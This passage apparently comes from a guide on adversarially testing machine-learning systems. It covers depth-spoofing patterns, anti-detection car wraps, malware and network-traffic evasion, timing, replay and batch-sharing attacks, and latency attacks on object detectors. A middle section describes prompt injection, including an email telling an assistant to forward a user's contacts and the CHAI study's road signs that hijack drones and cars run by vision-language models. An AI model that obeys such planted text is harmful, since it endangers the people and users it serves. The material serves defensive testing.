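An attacker can also change where an object seems to be. Many robots and some cars estimate distance with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. With focal length $f$ in pixels, cameras $B$ metres apart and a shift of $s$ pixels, the distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{s}.$$

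Suppose $fB = 120$ and the true shift is 6 pixels, so the object is 20 metres away. If its surface has a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels, a shift of 2 or 10 pixels matches almost as well, and the software may report a distance of 60 or 12 metres instead.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a study, due to be presented at a conference in November 2026, that exploits this ambiguity. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the vehicle behind measured part of it as closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. They found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and tested the attack in simulation and with a real vehicle at a closed site. The university's account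 gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how reliable the effect is. Fences and other regular patterns can cause the same error with no attacker present. A different kind of distance sensor might contradict the false reading.

Bill Swearingen, a security professional, runs noRecognition, a project that generates patterns meant to stop detection software from recognising the people or vehicles covered in them. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), his system had run about 31 million tests, adjusting a pattern whenever the software still recognised the object, and had beaten all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. At the Def Con security conference in August 2026, he and a video company covered a car in one of the patterns and drove it past a surveillance camera made by Flock, which sells licence-plate readers.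 Swearingen said afterwards, "We proved it was effective."

The search used open-source detectors that Swearingen could query as often as he liked, some of them related to software in commercial systems. A commercial camera adds its own optics, processing and possibly other models, so the tests alone don't show that the pattern works against one. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, calls the results promising but notes "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use". The only evidence for the claim about the Flock camera is Swearingen's own account of the drive. To support it, he would need repeated passes with and without the pattern, in mixed order, and the camera software's records of each pass. Even if a camera fails to detect the car, it may still read the number plate, which may be all that its operator wants.

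### Programs and network traffic

Most malware detectors convert a file $z$ into a list of features $\varphi(z)$, such as the permissions it requests or the functions it calls, and score that list rather than the file's bytes. A gradient can show which features to change, but there may be no working file with the resulting features. Researchers call the set of possible feature lists the feature space and the set of real files or messages the problem space.

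*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2020), by Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, sets out four constraints on attacks in the problem space:

- The attacker can use only the transformations available to them. Adding code to an app is usually easy, while removing a permission that the app needs may be impossible.
- The altered object must keep its meaning, so malware still has to do its damage.
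- It must be plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive preprocessing. If the gateway strips out unused code before scoring a file, an attack that relies on such code achieves nothing.

Changing a real file can also have side effects on other features. Suppose a linear detector gives a malicious app a score of +0.35 and blocks anything above zero. The attacker copies code from a harmless app to add a feature with a weight of −0.40. That feature alone would bring the score to −0.05, but the code needs two supporting functions that each add 0.10, so the score falls only to +0.15. A second such transplant would bring it to −0.05. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on Android malware detection that copied code from harmless apps and accounted for these side effects. In experiments on about 170,000 apps, they evaded a well-known detector and a version hardened against evasion,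 so the constraints did not make the attack impractical.

Network traffic has the same problem. Suppose a connection has 10 packets, each with 560 bytes of content and 40 bytes of addressing information, and a detector would consider it harmless if the average packet were below 400 bytes. An attack that changes the features directly can lower the average from 600 bytes without changing anything else. A real intruder has to split the 5,600 bytes of content into at least 16 packets. This lowers the average to 390 bytes, but it also raises the number of packets by 60% and the total size from 6,000 to 6,240 bytes, and the detector may use both as features. The connection may also last longer, and the receiving program has to reassemble the content correctly.

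This is how attacks designed for images produced the impossible network traffic that Vassilev and colleagues describe. A tester can avoid this fault by making only edits known to be possible and recomputing all the features after each edit.

A success rate should count only objects that still work at the end. Suppose 120 of 200 altered files get past the filter. On an isolated test machine, 90 of those still do what the original did, and 80 of the 90 also get through after the gateway has unpacked and cleaned them. The success rate is then 40%, compared with 60% if the test had used features alone.

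### Text that the model takes as an instruction

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this with ordinary text, without distorting pixels or rearranging bytes. For example, an email to be summarised can contain a sentence telling the assistant to forward the user's contacts. This attack is called prompt injection, and it is indirect when the instruction arrives inside material such as an email, a web page or a picture rather than from the user.

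Models that take both images and text can pick up such instructions from the physical world. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put text on signs to change the decisions of drones and vehicles that rely on these models. They assumed an attacker who could query the model and knew the task and the operator's instructions, but not the model's parameters. First, another language model proposes short commands, receives the results of testing them on a set of images, and builds up a small dictionary. The attack then tries combinations of command and colour, and concentrates its next trials around the best ones. The search looks for one sign that works in many images, much as the patch search does.

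The researchers tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's commercial model, and InternVL, an openly available one. In the landing task, a drone chose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the tracking task, CloudTrack, a research system for drones, looked for a particular police car, and the attacker put a sign on a civilian car. DriveLM, a research system for driving, chose the next manoeuvre. The researchers also put printed signs in front of a small robot car whose way was blocked. The table gives the share of cases in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The images in the first three rows were not used in the search.

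| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land on the crowded roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Accept the wrong car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Choose a wrong manoeuvre (DriveLM) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car proceeds, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car proceeds, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

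Even without a sign, InternVL gave the dangerous answer on DriveLM in a third of cases, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. The sign had more effect on GPT-4o than on InternVL in every task. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading of text. If they are right, improving a model's ability can also make it easier to attack.

An earlier version of *CHAI* (2025) reported 68.1% unsafe drone landings, the number used in press accounts such as The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*. The current version reports 72.75%. The other widely quoted figure, 81.8% for DriveLM, is the same in both versions. These rates are for GPT-4o on the images used in the search, but the rates on new images are nearly the same. The paper's introduction also gives a rate of up to 95.5% on the tracking task, but the highest rate in its results tables is 92.5%.

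The wording of the sign had the most effect. On the landing task with GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time. Phrases from the dictionary in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, and optimising both wording and colours raised this to 72.75%. The researchers also tried an ordinary adversarial patch on a third model, LLaVA. With full access to the model, a patch covering 5.5% of the picture raised the rate of unsafe landings from 0 to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to 40%. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that testing only pixel patterns would miss the easier attack. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the examples shown, so a filter that checks for English commands would not be enough.

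A sign tuned to one exact view did better on that view and worse elsewhere. It reached 84.4% on the images the researchers had optimised it for and 48.4% on new ones, where the sign made for many images reached about 71%. A tester who reports only results on the optimised images assumes that the attacker knows in advance which picture the drone will take.

In the robot-car test, GPT-4o recognised the obstacle and mentioned the risk of a collision, but still recommended going ahead because the sign suggested it was safe. Tests therefore have to score the command a model issues, not just whether it notices the hazard. They also have to include genuine signs, because a vehicle that ignored all text would otherwise pass every test and still drive past a road worker's handwritten "stop" sign.

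To test how a system handles files and messages, the tester can plant a harmless instruction in a document, such as a request to add a code word to the summary, and check whether the output changes. If the system can take actions, the test should also include an instruction to do something forbidden but harmless, such as sending a message to a test account. One try per document is too few. The Decoder reports that when attackers had ten attempts, targeted injections against Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, succeeded at least once in more than 30% of test cases. If all cases were alike and the attempts independent, each attempt would succeed only about 3.5% of the time.

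### From the digital test to the field

No single test covers all of this. A digital test can try thousands of variations but leaves out the printer, the lens and the rest of the system. A field test includes them but allows few attempts and makes it hard to tell why an attempt failed. The table lists four steps for the toll camera and the malware filter.

| Step | Toll camera | Malware filter | What the step leaves out |
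|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Paste patterns into stored pictures with simulated angles, light and blur | Make feasible edits to files and score them | Printing and optics; whether the files still work |
| Bench | Print the best patterns and photograph them with the same type of camera | Run the edited files on an isolated machine | Movement, weather and full distance; the gateway's other checks |
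| Closed site | Drive a real lorry past a spare camera connected to billing software | Send the files through a copy of the whole gateway | Traffic and changing seasons; real mail volume and busy analysts |
| Field | Drive through the toll, by day and by night, with the operator's consent | Send harmless stand-ins through the live gateway to test accounts | Repeatable conditions, large samples and a view of the model's scores |

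The tester should carry some failed patterns, as well as the successful ones, from each step to the next. The patch that works best on stored pictures may print badly, and a cruder one with large blocks of colour may survive printing. Running the same set at every step also shows where an attack fails. If its success rate falls from 80% in the digital test to 30% on the bench, the cause is in the printing or the optics. If the model misreads the lorry at the closed site and the bill is still correct, something after the model, perhaps the vehicle register, has caught the error. To diagnose this, the tester has to save the raw frames or files at every step and run them through the model again later.

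Simulation can reproduce some field conditions that bench tests leave out, including the system's reactions. Burbano and colleagues put their landing sign into a flight simulator with changing light, altitude and camera angle. The drone flew to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs with the sign and in none without it. The rate on stored images was about 72%, so single-image tests can understate the danger as well as overstate it. However, the simulated roofs differed from those in the stored images and had debris on them instead of people, which may explain some of the difference in rates.

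Small samples limit what a field test can establish. After $n$ failures and no successes, the highest success rate still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This limit is 63% for most of the combinations Wang and colleagues tested, each of which failed in all three runs. They argue that a few more runs would probably have changed nothing, because the results never varied, but three identical results are weak evidence about any one combination. Their overall finding is much firmer, since 84 of the 90 runs failed. Thirty failures in a row would lower the limit for a single combination to about 10%. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car for three runs with each sign, and they point out that the light would change during a session long enough for 30. Testers can reduce that problem by spreading the runs over several days and alternating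 altered and plain signs, so that both are tested in the same range of light.

Gupta and Passerone note that existing studies differ so much in data, models and measures that their results are hard to compare. They propose that each report state the model and its training, the severity of the changes, the random seeds, what the attacker knows and may change, which defences were running, and the number of trials. They also recommend plotting how performance declines as conditions get worse, and measuring harm through collisions, emergency braking and time to collision, for example. For the toll camera, the equivalent measure is the number of wrong bills per hundred passages.

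Some failures are too dangerous to test on a public road, even with the owner's consent. Wang and colleagues tested on an empty roof, kept their altered signs out of sight of nearby streets, and reported their results to the manufacturers. A tester who must test at 5 mph for safety can replay the recorded frames through the model at the rate a faster car's camera would capture them. This gives a rough idea of whether the attack depends on speed.

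## Testing the timing, order and source of the stream

A deployed model receives its inputs one after another, so an attacker can choose when to act as well as what to change. They may also be able to change the timing of data, replace live data with a recording, or send inputs that change the answers other users get. A test that scores each input on its own will miss most of these attacks.

### Choosing the moment

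In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) describes attacks on agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. An earlier attack altered every frame, but in Pong most of those changes accomplish little because the paddle's direction hardly matters while the ball is far away.

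Let $\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent gives to action $a$ when the screen shows $s$. The strategically timed attack alters a frame only if

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(s,a) - \min_a \pi(s,a) \ge \beta.$$

Suppose the threshold $\beta$ is 0.5. If the agent gives its three possible actions probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, then $c$ is 0.03 and the attacker waits. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, then $c$ is 0.88 and the attacker uses Carlini and Wagner's method to make the agent choose its least preferred action. Across five games, timing the attack this way reduced the agents' reward as much as altering every frame did, while altering a quarter of the frames.

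The rule is a heuristic, since an episode of $L$ frames has $2^L$ possible sets of frames to alter, far too many to search. The gap $c$ measures how strongly the agent prefers an action, which is not quite the same as how much the action matters, so an agent could be almost certain about a move that barely affects the score.

Lin and colleagues also tried to steer agents into a situation of the attacker's choice, which is the sequential counterpart of targeted misclassification. A separate model predicts what the screen will show after a sequence of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 that end closest to the chosen situation, and samples again around those. The attacker then alters the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence. At the next frame, the attacker plans again. This succeeded more than 70% of the time.

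An attacker with a fixed threshold can use up a small supply of alterations before the best input arrives. Mladenovic and colleagues (2021) treated the choice as a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer meets candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. With one alteration for $n$ inputs, the standard solution is to let the first $n/e$ (about 37%) go by, remember the most promising of them, and attack the first later input that beats it. This picks the best input about 37% of the time, compared with 1% for a random choice among 100. An attacker with $k$ alterations can use the $k$th most promising of the early inputs as the threshold. The calculation assumes a random order, which may be roughly right for unrelated emails but is wrong for a camera approaching a stop sign, because successive frames are alike and the sign grows steadily larger.

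Forecasts give the attacker another signal. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, attacked a network that predicts household electricity use one step ahead. Along with each forecast, the system gives an interval that should contain the true value with a set probability. Let $W_t$ be the width of that interval at step $t$, and let $T_t$ be the 90th percentile of recent widths. The attack alters the input only when

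$$W_t \ge T_t,$$

which happens in about one step in ten and needs no knowledge of future data. It assumes full access to the model. On the steps it altered, the forecast error was up to 2.17 times that of a non-selective attack on one dataset and up to 2.42 times on another.

The explanation in *INTARG* is doubtful because it treats a wide interval as a sign of high confidence, when a wide interval means that the forecaster is unsure. The paper also notes that intervals widen in volatile periods, so the rule probably selects moments when forecasts tend to be worse even without an attacker. Since the comparison covers only altered steps, some of the reported damage may be error that would have occurred without the attack. The advantage was also much smaller with the strongest of the three ways of altering inputs, where selection raised the error on the first dataset by only 13 to 15%. A tester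 who tries such a rule should also run the forecaster on the same steps without the alterations and report the difference.

A defender can compute the same signals as the attacker and reserve resource-intensive checks, such as a reading from a second sensor, for the steps that matter most. The attacker can respond by attacking at steps just below the defender's cut-off, where each success should do less damage. Checks that average over time are weaker. For example, an alarm that goes off when half of all frames look altered will not go off if the attacker alters a quarter of them.

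### Moving events across a window boundary

Many monitoring systems divide time into fixed windows and count the events in each. Suppose an alarm goes off when a ten-second window contains at least 100 failed logins. An attacker makes 160 failed attempts at 20 per second, from second 1 to second 9. All of them fall into the window from 0 to 10, and the alarm goes off. If the attacker starts five seconds later, the burst runs from second 6 to second 14, which puts 80 attempts in each of two adjacent windows, and the alarm does not go off.

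Overlapping windows solve this problem. If a new ten-second window starts every second, the one from 5 to 15 contains all 160 attempts. When windows of length $T$ start every $s$ seconds, at least one will contain all of any burst that lasts no longer than $T - s$. Starting a window every second means evaluating ten times as many windows, with more chances of a false alarm. Another option, which takes less computation, is to keep one set of ten-second windows but start it at a random, secret time. The burst then goes undetected only if a boundary falls within its middle two seconds, which happens 20% of the time.

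Neither remedy works if the attacker slows down. At eight attempts per second, the 160 attempts take 20 seconds, and no ten-second window can contain more than 80. A second alarm with a longer window would catch this attack, but the attacker could then slow down further, so the windows limit the speed of an attack without preventing it.

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (October 2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, tested this idea on intrusion detectors for industrial networks, where machines and sensors exchange readings and commands. In their Phantom State Attack, an intruder changes only the timing of its own packets. The detectors grouped each connection's packets into two-second windows and computed five features for each: the number of packets, their total size, the time they spanned, and the average and spread of the gaps between them.

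For a packet due at time $t$ and windows of length $T$, the distance to the nearest boundary is

$$d = \min\big(t \bmod T,\; T - (t \bmod T)\big).$$

The attack moves the packet just across that boundary if the required shift is within a budget $\min(\sigma, \Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the connection's own gaps and $\Delta$ is an overall cap. For example, a packet due at 5.7 seconds is 0.3 seconds from the boundary at 6. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 seconds and $\Delta$ is at least 0.3 seconds, the attack can move the packet. If $\sigma$ is only 0.1 seconds, the packet stays where it is, because the shift would stand out. The intruder never queries the detector, so a defense that looks for repeated queries would not catch the attack. The intruder needs a rough idea of the window length, which may be a common default.

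The table gives the attack's success rate, with a cap of one second, for five of the 14 categories of malicious traffic. The rate is the share of windows that the detector had caught before the attack and missed afterwards. ToN-IoT and DataSense are public collections of industrial traffic. Random forests and XGBoost both combine many decision trees.

| Malicious traffic | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
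|---|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT, flooding from many machines | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6% | 41% | 6% |
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| DataSense, reconnaissance | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| DataSense, slow connection exhaustion | 87% | 96% | 85% |

Moving a few packets changes a window much more in a slow attack, which may have only a few packets in each window, than in a heavy flood. The highest figures need some care, because Ennaji and colleagues count it as a success when the attack moves every packet out of a window and the window produces no record. The packets have only moved into the neighbouring window, where the detector may still catch them. An operator usually needs only one alarm per intrusion, so the intruder has to evade detection in every window. A tester should therefore count whole intrusions that raise no alarm.

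Larger shifts are easier to notice. In tests on the backdoor traffic, a monitor that compared expected and actual packet times missed 92% of the altered traffic when shifts were capped at 0.1 seconds and 34% when they were capped at one second. A monitor of the gaps between packets missed more than 91% throughout, partly because the attack is designed to stay within the normal variation that this monitor allows. Ennaji and colleagues also describe an older attack, TANTRA, that evaded detectors 99.99% of the time on average by giving malicious packets the timing of ordinary traffic. Unlike the Phantom State Attack, TANTRA needs a recording of ordinary traffic from the target network.

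### Moving events inside a window

Timing can also matter within a single time window. An event camera records each pixel's changes in brightness as they happen, with timestamps, instead of capturing frames. One program may count these events in coarse windows, while another uses their exact times. If an attacker moves an event to a different time in the same window, the first program's counts stay the same, but the second program may give a different answer.

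*Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* (Dipu, Miah and colleagues, September 2026) presents an attack that exploits this difference. Suppose each coarse window consists of $S$ short time steps. The attack can change the counts in those steps as long as their sum stays the same, which leaves $S - 1$ of $S$ directions free. With eight steps per window, 87.5% of the directions are invisible to the program that counts events per window. The attack uses the target model's gradient to choose which events to move, and moves at most 10% of events.

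The next table shows the share of hand gestures that each of four models recognised correctly before the attack but got wrong after it. The attack could move events anywhere within their window in the first column of results, but could move each event by only one short step in the second.

| Model | Anywhere in the window | One step at most |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking network, whose units exchange brief pulses | 82% | 35% |
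| Spiking network with a deeper design | 34% | 17% |
| Transformer | 51% | 58% |
| Recurrent network, which reads the steps in order | 99% | 99% |

Which events were moved mattered more than how many. When Dipu and colleagues moved randomly chosen events by the same amounts, the recurrent network's error rate was only 2%. The transformer's result is odd, because a tighter limit can't make the strongest possible attack stronger. Either the search failed to find better moves under the looser limit, or the two runs differed in some other way. Either way, 51% is not the worst the attack can do.

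The attack did not change the counts in the original windows, but it changed the counts in windows half as long by 14% on average, and randomly chosen windows revealed it 97.5% of the time. An attacker who must also preserve the counts in shifted windows has fewer possible changes to choose from. Adding two sets of shifted windows reduced the attack's success rate against the first spiking network from 75% to 37%, but the recurrent network still failed almost every time.

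A difference in the counts is also not enough to raise an alarm, because the defender has no unaltered copy to compare with and ordinary scenes vary too. In a separate test with random windows, a detector given the window schedule separated attacks from normal data almost perfectly, while one without it did little better than chance. The schedule therefore has to be available to the detector but hidden from the attacker.

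Longer windows make one of the two timing attacks harder and the other easier, because they have fewer boundaries for an intruder to exploit but leave more room for changes inside each window. A tester can check for both problems by replaying one recorded stream with several window lengths and starting points and counting how often the decision changes.

### What a trustworthy timestamp can prove

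A sensor can attach the time to each event and sign the two together with a secret key. Any later change to the time invalidates the signature. This would stop the event-camera attack by Dipu and colleagues, which rewrites timestamps after they leave the sensor and does not alter the light that reaches the camera. The signed time would also reveal a device on the network that holds messages back, because the gap between the signed time and the arrival time would grow.

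Signed timestamps do not protect against the Phantom State Attack, because the intruder sends each packet at the time its timestamp records.

They also depend on the clocks being right. Two machines typically synchronise by exchanging messages and assuming that travel takes equally long in both directions. If a hidden device delays the messages in one direction by $D$, the clock will be wrong by

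$$\frac{D}{2}.$$

A device that delays clock synchronisation messages by 200 milliseconds in one direction causes a clock error of 100 milliseconds. Signing the messages doesn't prevent this, because the device doesn't change them. Ennaji and colleagues cite a demonstration of such a device, which the synchronisation protocol could not detect, and later work that proposes measuring and correcting the difference in delay between the two directions. In a car travelling at 50 km/h, a timing difference of 100 milliseconds between a camera and a laser scanner shifts their measured positions for a stationary object about 1.4 metres apart. Ennaji and colleagues also cite an experiment in which deliberate mistiming made systems that combine the two sensors worse at detecting objects, and late laser data did far more harm than late camera data.

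### Replaying old data

Replaying a recording of normal operation can hide an attack better than any optimised pattern, because every value in the recording is genuine. A car's components exchange messages over the controller area network (CAN), which has no built-in way to verify the sender. An attacker who controls one device on the network can therefore record valid messages and resend them later.

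*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors on traffic from a real car, with attacks added afterwards. In an injection replay, the attacker inserts old messages among the current ones. In a masquerade replay, the attacker silences the real sender and sends old messages at the sender's normal rate. The table shows the share of malicious messages that each type of detector caught in these attacks and, for comparison, in one that gradually changes a reading, such as speed, to a false value.

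| Detector | Injection replay | Masquerade replay | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks one message at a time | 0% | 0.1% | 43% |
| Reconstructs windows of 40 messages | 42% | 36% | 78% |
| Predicts the next message from the last 39 (four versions) | 54–69% | 21–27% | 62–63% |

The first detector can't catch a replay, because each message is valid on its own. The others can detect only the break where the old sequence meets the new one. Their detection rates were modest, and they raised many false alarms. In the masquerade test, only 14 to 17% of the messages that the four predictors flagged were malicious.

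Longari and colleagues also used gradients to alter the malicious messages. With full access to the detector, their strongest method reduced the detection rate by an average of 31 percentage points, compared with about 10 points when the attacker had to use a substitute detector. Having the target's training data instead of only similar data made no difference on average. Alterations developed on a substitute sometimes made the attack easier to detect. In other cases, the altered messages evaded detection only because they had become almost identical to normal ones, so they would no longer have affected the car. A tester should not count these as successes, just as with altered malware that no longer runs.

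Messages on a CAN network also pass too quickly for an attacker to run a long search on each one. Longari and colleagues therefore prepared undetected attack sequences in advance and looked for points in the traffic where the preceding messages matched those before the original attack. Such points were common for two of the 12 message types, whose readings changed slowly, with almost 1,800 for one sequence, but rare for the other ten. About 95% of insertions succeeded when an average of 38 preceding messages were identical. The researchers worked with recorded traffic and had no test car, so they could not observe how the other devices would react.

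Cryptography deals with replay more directly than a learned detector does. The sender adds a counter to each message, along with a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute from the content and the counter. The receiver rejects any message whose counter is not higher than the last one it accepted, so a recorded message fails however normal it looks. But an attacker who takes over the sending device also gets its key and can sign false readings. Space is also limited on CAN, where a message carries at most 64 bits of data and a 32-bit tag would take up half of them.

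Comparing several sensors also makes replay harder. Ennaji and colleagues describe an experiment on industrial monitors in which replay worked poorly when the attacker controlled fewer than 95% of the readings, because the old values no longer agreed with the live ones. This protection is limited, since attackers in the same experiment could hide by altering a subset of readings to fit the known relationships between sensors.

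### Replacing the camera

In a remote identity check, customers film their faces. An attacker who wears a mask or holds up a photograph still has to pass the check using the real camera. In an injection attack, software on the attacker's device replaces the camera's output with a prepared video, which has no screen edges, reflections or paper texture for the check to detect.

A service can ask the user to do something unpredictable, such as turn their head to the left or read out a random number. This defeats a simple recording but not software that generates a matching face during the check. A test should therefore include both a replay of an earlier successful session and video that responds to the instructions.

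Capture attestation checks the source of the video. Secure hardware in the camera or phone signs each recording as it is captured, together with a random number that the service has just issued. A prepared video has no valid signature, and an old recording contains the wrong number. However, the signature proves only which device recorded the light and when. An attacker can still point an approved camera at a high-quality screen, so the service still has to detect physical fakes, as it does with masks and photographs. Some customers' devices will also lack this feature. If the service offers them another route, attackers can claim to need it too, so the tester has to try that route as well.

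### Sharing a batch with the attacker

Services often process inputs from several people in one batch to make better use of the hardware. Normally this doesn't affect the answers, but it can if the model uses test-time adaptation, which means it adapts to the data it receives in service. A simple version subtracts the current batch's average from each internal feature, which helps the model cope with a new camera or a change in the weather.

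Take a malware filter that blocks a file if some feature is more than 2 above the batch average. An honest user's file has a value of 3, and the other nine files in the batch have a value of 2. The average is 2.1, the difference is 0.9, and the file passes. Now an attacker fills four of the nine other places with files that have a value of −2. The average becomes

$$\frac{3 + 5 \times 2 + 4 \times (-2)}{10} = 0.5,$$

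so the difference rises to 2.5 and the filter blocks the honest file, which nobody has altered. The attacker could also use large values to raise the average and get a malicious file through. If the model keeps its adjustments after the batch, the damage spreads to later users and the attack becomes a form of poisoning, like the spammer's harmless messages in the scenario from Barreno and colleagues.

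In some mixture-of-experts language models, one user's input can also change another user's answer. In these models, a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to one or a few of many smaller networks, called experts. Some implementations limit how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch. Suppose a batch has 320 tokens, each token goes to one of eight experts, and each expert accepts 50. An attacker sends 60 tokens that all go to the same expert. If they come first in the batch, they take all 50 places, and another user's tokens routed to that expert skip it or go to a less suitable one, which may change that user's answer. If the other user's tokens come first, they get their places and the attack fails. Models without such a limit do not drop tokens this way, though an overloaded expert may still slow them down.

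A tester can check for these effects by submitting the same input alone, then in batches with different inputs and in different positions. Rounding may cause tiny differences in the scores, but a changed decision needs an explanation. The tester should also resubmit the original input afterwards to check whether the model has kept any adjustment.

The direct defence is batch isolation, in which inputs from different parties never share a batch, or at least never share averages or limited places. Smaller batches use the hardware less efficiently, and an average over two or three inputs is too erratic to be much use for adaptation. Separating customers may not be enough. All the mail at a company's gateway belongs to one customer, but it comes from both honest senders and attackers. The filter would have to separate senders, and an attacker can invent as many senders as they like. Where adaptation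 isn't essential, it is safer to fix the averages before deployment, although accuracy will be lower when conditions change.

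## Testing for slowdown and exhausted computing power

Testing for latency attacks means measuring how much time, energy or computation the system spends on inputs that someone has designed to be expensive.

### How one input can cost more than another

Many image classifiers apply the same multiplications to every picture of a given size, so their running time hardly depends on the picture's content. In other systems, the amount of computation varies with the input. An object detector compares overlapping boxes, and a tracker matches the remaining boxes with objects from earlier frames. Some networks stop early when their confidence in a prediction is high enough. A language model generates tokens until it produces one that marks the end of its answer. An attacker can therefore increase the computation an input requires without making the input larger, by causing more boxes, more tracked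 objects, fewer early stops or more tokens. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), calls this intermediate-work amplification.

Flooding a server works through the number of requests instead. Suppose a service has ten processors and an ordinary request keeps one of them busy for 0.1 seconds. A flood has to bring in 100 requests a second to occupy all ten. If each attack request costs 30 times as much, 3.3 requests a second are enough. Defences that count requests or reject large ones may let them all through, because each request looks normal and there are few of them. (Manipulated timestamps can also make data late, and chaff can exhaust human reviewers, but neither depends on extra computation.)

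### Measuring a slowdown

The amplification factor is the cost of an attack input divided by the cost of a comparable ordinary input. If $M$ measures the cost, in seconds, joules, boxes or tokens, and $B$ is a set of ordinary inputs, the factor for an attack input $x'$ is

$$\mathrm{AF}_M(x') = \frac{M(x')}{\operatorname{median}_{x_0 \in B} M(x_0)}.$$

The inputs in $B$ should match $x'$ in size and type of task, and the tester should run them on the same hardware with the same settings and load. If the attacker made $x'$ by altering an ordinary input, the resource use of that original input is the better denominator. Timing one attack input a hundred times measures timing noise, but not how much the attack's effect varies between inputs.

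A system with deadlines needs a second measure. If a frame is due at time $d$ and the system finishes it at time $f$, the slack is $d - f$, and the system missed the deadline if the slack is negative. In their survey, Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the rise in the share of missed deadlines in percentage points, because the share without an attack is often close to zero, which would make a ratio mean little. The longest run of misses also matters. One late frame may be harmless, but after ten in a row at 30 frames a second, a car has gone a third of a second without a timely result.

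The slowdown of one stage says little until the tester knows how much of the total time that stage takes. If a stage normally takes a share $s$ of the running time, the attack makes it $a$ times slower, and the stages run one after another, the whole system becomes slower by a factor of

$$(1 - s) + s a = 1 + s(a - 1).$$

According to the survey, SlowTrack, an attack on the cameras of self-driving cars, made the tracking stage 453.8 times slower on average and the whole camera pipeline 28.4 times slower. If nothing else slowed down, tracking took about 6% of the pipeline's time before the attack. By contrast, doubling the time of a stage that takes 60% makes the whole pipeline only 1.6 times slower.

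### Filtering boxes

Object detectors usually draw many overlapping boxes around each object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) reduces them to one. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides NMS into four tasks: remove boxes with low confidence, sort the rest, calculate how much pairs of boxes overlap, and delete those that overlap with one with higher confidence. Since $n$ boxes form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, 100 boxes need at most 4,950 comparisons and 10,000 boxes need up to about 50 million. The attack raises the confidence of boxes across the image so that more survive the first task.

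According to the survey, *Overload* made processing a single image up to ten times slower, and Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) increased NMS time by up to 550% on a small detector.

The number of boxes does not reliably predict the delay, though. The survey also describes an attack called Groundswell, which raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000. The number of possible pairs rose about 36,000-fold, but the total time rose only 2.7-fold, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. The rest of the detector did not slow down, and graphics processors (GPUs) can make many comparisons at once. The attack was also easy to notice, because the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found before. Under a weaker version of the attack, the detector still found 64% of them and took 24.0 milliseconds.

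### Do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis and colleagues (2025) re-tested the four attacks of this kind that had public code: Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and Beyond PhantomSponges. Their evaluation framework, EVADE, covered 15 detectors from the YOLO family, seven hardware platforms, three file formats for deployed models and three datasets. It also included models that store their numbers in 8 bits to save time. They generated 114 sets of altered pictures.

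The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions, or even between sizes of the same version, so an attacker would have to know the exact model. Phantom Sponges and Beyond PhantomSponges each use one fixed pattern for all pictures, and those patterns failed on a different dataset, even when both datasets showed road traffic. Changing the file format did not stop the attacks, and Overload also worked on the 8-bit models.

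Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS on each platform with artificial sets containing different numbers of boxes, then determined how many boxes it would take to exceed a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. When NMS ran on a GPU, no attack could produce enough boxes to exceed the limit, partly because the detectors cap the number they pass on at 25,000 for YOLOv5 and 8,000 for the later YOLOv8. When NMS ran on a CPU, attacks could delay YOLOv5 by up to two seconds, but YOLOv8 by less than half a second. They conclude that the attacks, in their current form, are "just fantasy".

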